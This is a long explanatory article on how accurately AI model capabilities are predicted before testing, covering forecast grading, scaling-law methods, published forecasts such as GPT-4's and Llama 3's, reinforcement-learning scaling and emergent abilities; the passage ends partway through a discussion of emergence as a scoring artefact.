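# How accurately a new AI model's capabilities are predicted before it is tested

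## What is a prediction made before evaluation, and how is it graded?

An advance prediction of an AI model's capability is a statement about what the model will be able to do, recorded before the predictor knows the result. "Capability" means what a model can do when competent people try to get the best from it, which can be much more than a casual user sees. Developers make these predictions when they plan a training run. Outside evaluators, who test models independently of the companies that build them, make them by extending trends in earlier results, and forecasters make them in tournaments and surveys. The predictions matter for safety because developers must make some decisions, such as which safeguards to prepare, before testing is finished.

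### The order of events

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. In pre-training, developers train a "base model" on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to tools, filters and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), release it, and monitor it after release.

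Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so "before testing" has no single date. A prediction made late in this process may draw on earlier test results that already reveal much of what it is meant to predict.

| Time of the prediction | What the developer can know | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Planned data and computing power, results of smaller models, public trends | Whether the run goes to plan, and everything after it |
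| During pre-training | The error so far, scores of intermediate copies of the model | The final error, the effect of post-training |
| During post-training | The base model's scores on early tests | Gains from further training, tools and scaffolding |
| Just before release | Most of the developer's own test results | Tests that outsiders have yet to run, effects in the world |

Outsiders often have only public trends and announcements to go on, right up to release.

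The date on a prediction can also mislead graders, who should care about what information the prediction used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted one measure of GPT-4's error shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results. It also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training ended, using only information from before training began. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for this sequence, since the report contains both the predictions and the results.

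### What the prediction is about

"Predicting a model" can mean predicting any of four quantities, and accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

Training loss measures how badly a language model guesses the next fragment of a passage during pre-training. Researchers predict it with a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to its size, training data or computation. Loss is the easiest target to predict, but the least informative about capabilities a user might want or a regulator might fear. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities.

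A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It is closer to what people care about than training loss is, but it changes less smoothly as models scale up. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model puts on each wrong option as well as on the right one. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it.

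One kind of score is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon is much shorter when the required probability is higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, the best systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks of just over two hours, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

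A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In principle, a model either crosses the threshold or does not, but two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether it has. A prediction about a threshold is therefore partly a prediction about the developer's judgement. Sometimes the developer does not reach a definite answer. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. A forecaster who had given a 20% chance of such a model crossing the threshold would have had trouble telling whether it had.

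A model's real-world effect is the hardest thing to predict. Much of the safety discussion concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. In one study it cites, experienced programmers working on complex coding tasks believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19%. Even a perfect forecast of the model's coding scores would not have helped anyone predict that slowdown.

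For any of the four targets, a prediction can concern one named model or the best model that anyone has by a given date. If five developers are each about to release a model, and each model has an independent 20% chance of passing some test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Predictions about the best model also depend on release dates, so a predicted result that arrives a week after the deadline counts as a miss, even if the forecaster understood the technology well. A developer choosing safeguards for its next model needs a prediction about that model, and forecasts about the best model on some date provide one only indirectly.

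### Forms of forecast, and how to mark them

A point forecast is a single number, such as "60% on this benchmark". An interval is a range with a stated confidence, such as "between 50% and 70%, with 90% confidence". A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. An upper bound is a ceiling, such as "no more than 70%". Safety arguments tend to need upper bounds because the concern is that a model can do more than people think. A bound of 100% on a benchmark is useless because no score can exceed it. An upper bound should also have a stated confidence. Results should exceed an upper bound stated with 95% confidence about one time in twenty. Without a stated confidence, nobody can tell whether a single breach is due to bad luck or a bad method.

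The simplest measure for a point forecast is the signed error, which is the result minus the prediction, so a positive number means the forecaster guessed too low. The absolute error drops the sign. Both are necessary because misses in opposite directions cancel out in the average signed error. If a forecaster predicts 60 twice and the results are 70 and 50, the average signed error is zero, but the average absolute error is 10 points. A large average signed error suggests that the forecaster tends to miss in one direction, which can be corrected for. The same difference in benchmark points can also represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a ratio ("twice as long as predicted") is more sensible for them than a difference in minutes.

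Interval predictions are graded by counting how often the result lands inside the interval. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their predictions come true, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result nine times in ten over the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% intervals for a new model's scores on ten benchmarks, and only six results land inside. To see how surprising that would be if the forecaster were calibrated, assume that each interval has a 10% chance of missing and that the ten are independent. The chances of few misses are then as follows.

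| Misses out of ten | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9¹⁰ | 34.9% |
| 1 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ | 38.7% |
| 2 | 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ | 19.4% |
| 3 | 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ | 5.7% |

These add up to 98.7%, so a calibrated forecaster would miss four or more only 1.3% of the time, and this forecaster was very probably overconfident. Eight hits would be very weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster gets eight or fewer about 26% of the time.

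This calculation assumes that the ten intervals miss independently, but intervals about one model can easily miss together, for instance because the developer used far more computing power than the forecaster assumed. In the extreme case, where either all ten miss or none do, a calibrated forecaster misses all ten a tenth of the time. Ten predictions about one model are therefore weaker evidence of a forecaster's calibration than one prediction about each of ten models.

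For probabilities the usual mark is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is (f − o)². Over N questions the forecaster's score is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that a model will cross a threshold scores 0.01 if it stays below and 0.81 if it crosses, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the Brier score is "strictly proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Absolute error, without the squaring,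 lacks this property. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected absolute error is p + f(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in f, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by forecasting 0%.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which matters for forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, even though one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely, and it takes a very large number of questions to find out who was right. Raw Brier scores also can't show which of two forecasters is better if they answered different questions, because one may have had an easier set. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a version of the score that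 adjusts for difficulty.

Graders judge a forecast's error by comparing it with the error of a simple method. The "no change" baseline repeats the last known result, and the "trend continues" baseline extends the recent trend. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% and has been rising by 10 points a year, a forecaster predicts 55% for next year, and the result is 52%. The forecaster missed by 3 points, "no change" missed by 12, and "trend continues" missed by 2, so the forecaster beat the first baseline but not the second. Forecasters can outperform the "trend continues" baseline on trend breaks, which are results outside the range that the earlier rate of progress implied.

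The baselines are harder to beat than they seem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier tournaments. The institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved and reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that individual forecasters beat neither baseline. The questions covered weapons and energy as well as AI, and many concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't occur, for which "no change" is a very good guess. AI benchmark scores change faster, so the trend is the more important baseline for them.

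Score predictions can be compared with an even cruder baseline, which is to guess the average score every time. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models predict benchmark results from written descriptions alone. For results from 2025, the best predictor was off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23 points for the baseline.

### Why grading is hard

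Grading a forecast requires a definite result to compare it with, and often there isn't one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets out what a score depends on besides the model: the benchmark version, the prompting, the computing power the model may use while answering, the judge that marks the answers, and the date.

Several of these are part of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation keeps improving after the forecast, and even after the model's release. A forecaster may predict 60%, see the model score 60% at launch, and find a year later that someone with better scaffolding has got 75% from the same model. The forecast correctly predicted the launch score but underestimated the model's capability. The best known performance of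 a fixed model on a fixed test can only rise, so later elicitation can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. A forecast should therefore name the conditions and date of the test that will be used to grade it.

Benchmarks also change. The evaluation organisation METR, which publishes the best-known time-horizon measurements, replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems that have results on both. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line through the results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means that a model with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. The exact figure is unreliable, because there are only seven systems and the interval nearly reaches 1. Still, a single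 conversion factor is not enough to grade a forecast made on the old version against a result from the new one. METR's programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, so there is little to check it against, and a flaw in its test would misgrade many forecasts at once.

A company that makes ten private predictions, gets five right and publishes only those five has a perfect public record. Registering every prediction in advance solves this problem by letting readers count the failures. In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before large training runs begin, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

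Statements of surprise are weaker evidence still. Researchers who write that a result surprised them usually haven't recorded what score they expected, so nobody can compute an error. They may have expected a lower score, may have had no expectation, or may remember their earlier view as more definite than it was. Forecasts of very distant or vague events do record an expectation, but there is no result to compare it with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that forecasters cannot be calibrated directly on general AI and need a track record on questions that resolve in six to 24 months.

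Predictions are also used in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a definition that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes from other industries. Anything offered to support a claim in that argument is assurance evidence, and in the paper's sketch of a case for a current model, this includes a forecast of how much later improvements will add to the model's capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that work on frontier AI mostly builds these cases around deployment, whereas in aviation or nuclear power the case starts with the design. If a safety case for an AI model started at the design stage, there would be no test results for that model, so any claim about its capabilities would have to be a prediction.

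## How well can a large model be predicted from smaller ones?

Developers predict a large model by training several much smaller ones in the same way, fitting a curve to the results, and extending the curve to the size they plan to build. They usually measure size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The method predicts training loss very well, even when the large model takes thousands of times as much compute as the small ones. It predicts average scores over many tests to within a few points, usually across smaller gaps in compute. Predictions for single tests are less reliable. Some are accurate to within a point or two, but some tests follow no usable curve at all. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, follows different curves, which researchers can extend only a little way.

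### The forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI wanted a forecast of GPT-4 largely as a check on its own engineering. A run of that size was too big for extensive tuning, so the company tuned its methods on small models and needed to know whether they would carry over. It fitted the small models' losses with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute and a, b and c are constants that the fit determines. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because nobody can guess every next word.

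Suppose that b is −0.05. Multiplying compute by 10,000 then multiplies the first term by 10,000^−0.05, or 0.63. If b were −0.06, the factor would be 0.58. A small error in the exponent therefore only modestly affects a forecast of loss, even when extrapolating to far more compute.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss early in its training run, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, because loss on such a large body of text is less noisy than most other measures. The company reports "high accuracy" and shows the result on a chart, but doesn't give the error as a number.

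The forecast for HumanEval, the set of Python problems, was more ambitious. Here OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and a different formula:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. The average can't be calculated if a model never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model used in it could solve at least once, given a large number of attempts.

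For the registered predictions, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This prediction of a useful skill was made in advance and across a thousandfold gap in compute. But it left out the hardest problems, which matters a lot for safety. The worry about a new model is that it will do things its predecessors could not do at all, and this method has no data on such tasks. OpenAI conjectured that the same relationship holds for every problem in the set, including those too hard to measure in small models. It also acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, citing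 a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Its plan to register predictions before later runs would be most useful if it included some of these hard-to-predict cases.

Predicting GPT-4's performance was harder for outsiders because OpenAI kept the model's size and compute secret. In February 2023, a month before the release, one independent forecaster published a set of predictions and later graded them. The forecaster guessed GPT-4's compute, used public scaling laws to estimate the resulting loss, and converted that loss into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using a straight line fitted to earlier models' results. The predicted score was 79.4%, compared with GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%.

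The forecast of 79.4% was closer to GPT-4's score of 86.4% than the previous record of 75.2% was, so it beat the "no change" baseline. In a retrospective, the forecaster put the relative error at about 8% and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader objected that the forecast implied 20.6% wrong answers, about one and a half times GPT-4's actual 13.6%. Comparing error rates is the better measure, because relative error in the score makes almost any forecast look good near the top of the scale.

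Part of the error probably came from the number of operations the forecaster assumed. That number was 5.6 × 10²⁴, and a later outside estimate was 2.2 × 10²⁵, about four times as many. An outsider who misjudges the number of operations can make a wrong prediction even with an accurate curve.

### From loss to test scores

The GPT-4 forecaster used a simple version of the two-step method. The first step predicts the model's loss from its planned size, and the second converts that loss into a test score. The curve for the second step is often a sigmoid, an S-shape that stays near the score for random guessing while a model is weak, then rises and flattens near the top.

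*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta also used small training runs to choose the model's size. Their trend, extended to the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, suggested 402 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta built a model with 405 billion. The published score forecast, for a set of grade-school science questions called ARC Challenge, extended the curve by a factor of roughly 10,000 and was slightly too low. The distance is impressive, but one success on one benchmark can't show how often the method works.

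Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give a better idea of how accurate such predictions are, because they tried eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They used the ladder to predict the performance of two models from the open OLMo 2 series, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

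For the first step they used

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model trains on. Treating the two separately matters because developers often train a model on far more text than would minimise loss for the compute, so two models with equal compute can differ. The loss in question is also specific to each benchmark. It measures how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answers.

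The second step converts this loss to accuracy with a sigmoid:

Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 data points from the ladder models, most of them from copies saved partway through training. Predictions for both targets were within 2 points of the actual scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

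The method did worst on the two ARC sets, where its predictions were too low. On ARC Challenge, the error was about 17% of the actual score for both target models. Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was also too low, though by much less. Underprediction is a problem for a safety argument because the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

A developer could have anticipated some of these errors by checking how noisy each benchmark was. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss on each benchmark varied across its last ten saved copies, and found that noisier benchmarks had larger prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.82. They had already dropped two benchmarks from the main test for being noisy, so their average errors cover only benchmarks that looked fairly predictable from the start.

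The error also depended on which kind of loss was used in the intermediate step of the calculation. Replacing the benchmark-specific loss with loss on ordinary web text cut the error on ARC Challenge for the smaller target model from 16.9% to 1.4%, but on MMLU it raised the error for the larger target model from 0.7% to 5.0%. Someone predicting a new model has to choose a kind of loss before seeing the result, so the expected error in practice is larger than the error of the best method for each benchmark.

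The format of the questions also limits the method. Bhagia and colleagues scored a model by which answer's text it gave the highest probability. In the more familiar format, the model is shown the options and must answer with a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. Every model on the ladder was smaller than that, so there would have been nothing to extrapolate from. Free-form tasks, such as writing a program, are harder still to predict, because there is no single correct text and it is unclear what loss to use.

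### One step instead of two

Using two curves means that errors in the first feed into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for going straight from compute to score. Working at Apple, they carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted twelve benchmarks with

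−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. This is nearly OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms. Suppose a model scores 40% and α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies −log(Q) by 0.63, which takes the score to 56%, 69% and 79% in turn. The gains shrink as the score approaches 100%.

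Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones, with an average error of 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In a direct comparison, the one-step formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step versions often fitted the small models more closely but still predicted the large ones worse, so a close fit to existing data is poor evidence that a forecast will be right.

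Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. But the two teams used different formulas and extrapolated over different distances. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted. By the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, Bhagia and colleagues' largest ladder model took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Their two OLMo targets took about 80 and 200 times as many. Krajewski and colleagues' results are good evidence for the one-step method over short distances, but they don't show which method to trust when the target has a hundred times the compute.

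Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because those results were erratic. They found that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. They report average errors but no calibrated intervals, so a developer who needs an upper bound would have to work one out separately.

### Using other developers' models

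All of these methods require training a family of small models, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Different developers get very different results from the same compute, so a simple curve of score against compute fits such a mixed collection badly.

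Their solution starts from the fact that models' scores on common benchmarks rise and fall together. They applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. Three such combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation across a set of standard benchmarks. The first was roughly general ability, and the other two leaned towards reasoning and programming. If S is a model's position on these three scales, their account has two parts:

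S = θ log(C) + ν

log(E/(1 − E)) = β·S + α

In the first equation, θ and ν differ between model families, so some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. In the second, E is the error rate on a harder task, and β and α are the same for every model. Anyone can estimate β and α from public scores without knowing how the models were trained.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version, then predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. Their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, including on some tasks that other researchers had called emergent. They also used weaker models' results to estimate GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that takes many actions in a row). GPT-4's score was already public, so this was a backtest, and it covered only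 one or two strong models.

The more convincing test came in September 2024, when Ruan and colleagues checked the formulas they had published in May against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the predictions matched the results well. Those for grade-school mathematics with plain prompting were "a bit off", in the paper's words, but still better than predictions from compute.

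S comes from the model's own benchmark scores, so the second equation can't predict a new model's results on the hard tests until someone has trained it and run the simple ones. This still helps an evaluator who has results from the simple tests and wants to predict the result of an expensive one, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to start a training run unless the developer also trusts the first equation for its own model family. Ruan and colleagues add that their method doesn't account for models that have seen benchmark questions in training, and that they mostly studied simple prompting, without further training or heavy computation when answering.

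### How often the curves hold

Successful forecasts don't show how many other benchmarks would have been forecast badly. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this with a backtest on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The research group fitted curves to the smaller models' results and compared the predictions with the larger models' results, which it had held back. For models with ten times the compute, predictions of average scores on two large collections of tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The error grew as the gap in compute widened.

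| Forecast | Compute beyond the fitted models | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000× | "High accuracy", no figure |
| OpenAI, part of HumanEval | At least 1,000× | No figure, too high on the easiest group |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC Challenge | About 10,000× | Slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks | About 80× and 200× | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
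| Epoch AI, averages over many tasks | 10× | 6 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7× | 2.0 points on average |

Epoch AI's error was larger than the ladder's even though it predicted over a much shorter distance. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI had to combine models that different teams had trained in different ways, while Bhagia and colleagues kept the architecture and data mixture constant. A developer predicting its own next model has the same advantage, as long as it doesn't change its methods.

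Single tasks were less predictable than averages. Epoch AI could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average. If the errors on 25 tasks were independent and typically 10 points each, the error of the average would typically be 2 points. Dangerous capabilities tend to be specific, so safety forecasts usually can't benefit from this cancellation. Epoch AI also found that when scores rise steeply, later scores are hard to predict without data from models that have already made some progress.

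In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because the steps used to calculate them weaken the correlation with compute. They measured this correlation at each step for individual questions from twelve benchmarks, using five model families. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

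Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options makes scores harder to predict, because they then depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. Its probability for the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might imply, but it now gets the question wrong. Using a Brier score instead doesn't fix this, because it is calculated from the rescaled probabilities, which already depend on the wrong options.

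In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use, or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues found that performance on 61% of tasks didn't follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail, because a different curve might fit some of those tasks. Some irregular cases may also come from too little data. In one of the two sets of experiments they compared, a reading-comprehension test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Still, the tasks were standard ones, and a developer who picked one and assumed it would follow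 the usual line would be wrong more often than not.

The same paper shows that seemingly minor details of an experiment can change its result. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets by plotting models' scores against their loss on a third body of text. On one question-answering test, switching that third text from web pages to computer code reversed which dataset looked better. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both sets of experiments, three scaled differently between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one set but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

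These predictions fail partly because the models being compared differ in more than size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this literature, calls the record of scaling laws for test scores mixed. It also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability even when the model's size, architecture and settings change, as long as the training data stays the same. Developers do change their data between generations, often to make the next model better at something specific. Krajewski and colleagues found an extreme case. When they trained models only on a general web dataset, scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of random guessing, so a curve fitted to those scores could not have predicted how models trained on a better mixture would perform.

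### Reinforcement learning and today's models

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, and concluded that its exam skills came mainly from pre-training. A prediction of the base model's exam results was therefore roughly a prediction of the finished model's. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, so a forecast of a finished model needs another curve for the gains from this stage.

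*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers found this curve more stable than the power laws used for pre-training, after dropping the earliest part of each run. They measured success on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so it is unclear how well the curve predicts other skills.

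According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most runs with limited compute end before the curve flattens toward its ceiling, so several teams use a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In the invented example below, a model scores 20% after one unit of compute and 30% after ten, and three curves pass exactly through both points.

| Compute | Sigmoid with a 60% ceiling | Sigmoid with a 90% ceiling | Straight line |
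|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 (known) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 66% | 60% |

The choice of curve hardly matters at 100 units, but at 10,000 it changes the prediction by 13 points, and the first two results don't show which curve is right. Real runs provide more than two results, but the problem is the same if they all come from the early part of the curve.

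*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested both formulas. Each explained over 99% of the variation in the known results on average. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but more variable for coding and planning, where training was noisier. A twofold extrapolation is far smaller than the ten-thousandfold one in OpenAI's loss forecast. Coding and planning are also more relevant than mathematics to evaluators' concerns about autonomous systems.

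Pre-training loss is still a good predictor of a model's performance after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning and found that those with lower pre-training loss did better. The correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest among models with the most reinforcement learning. Loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning. This may be because a base model's score depends partly on whether it has learned to present its answers properly, and further training removes this source of noise.

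Pre-training fits therefore still help with today's models, mostly by showing which of a developer's base models will be stronger. To predict the score itself, the developer also has to know how much reinforcement learning the model will get and how much each additional unit will raise the score. A developer planning ten times as much reinforcement learning as in its last model would be well outside the twofold range in which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found forecasts reliable, even for mathematics.

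## Why do some abilities appear without being predicted?

An ability often surprises forecasters because small models all score near zero on the usual test, even while they are improving. A more sensitive test would have shown many of the reported surprises coming. Other abilities seem to have a real threshold, below which researchers have found no useful progress, and whether a given model acquires them can depend on luck in training. Researchers' early-warning methods work only for abilities someone has thought to look for, and the evidence that these methods work comes from small models or short extrapolations.

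### The original claim

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compared predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Loss is an average over a very wide range of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that range, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Someone who had seen only the results below 6 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect 80%. The paper warned that a harmful ability could appear in the same way.

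*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases, in which scores stayed near random guessing up to a certain scale and then rose well above it. In one case, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change.

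Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in methods for improving models' answers. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. One way of training models to follow instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but improved that of models with around 100 billion. An evaluator who tried these methods on small models would have rejected them, then tested large models without them and underestimated what those models could do.

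The size at which an ability appears also changes over time. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to beat chance on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, while DeepMind's Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA later outscored the largest GPT-3 on the same exam with less compute, because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. A safety rule that assumes an ability needs a certain number of parameters can therefore go out of date quickly.

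### How a test can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only when all ten are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number right out of ten | Score (p¹⁰) |
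|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

As p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the score rises from about 3% to about 60%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, so it would look no different from a model that can't do the task.

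The same reasoning helps explain GPT-3's addition scores. If the model gets each of an answer's three digits right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step is still large, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in model size with no model in between.

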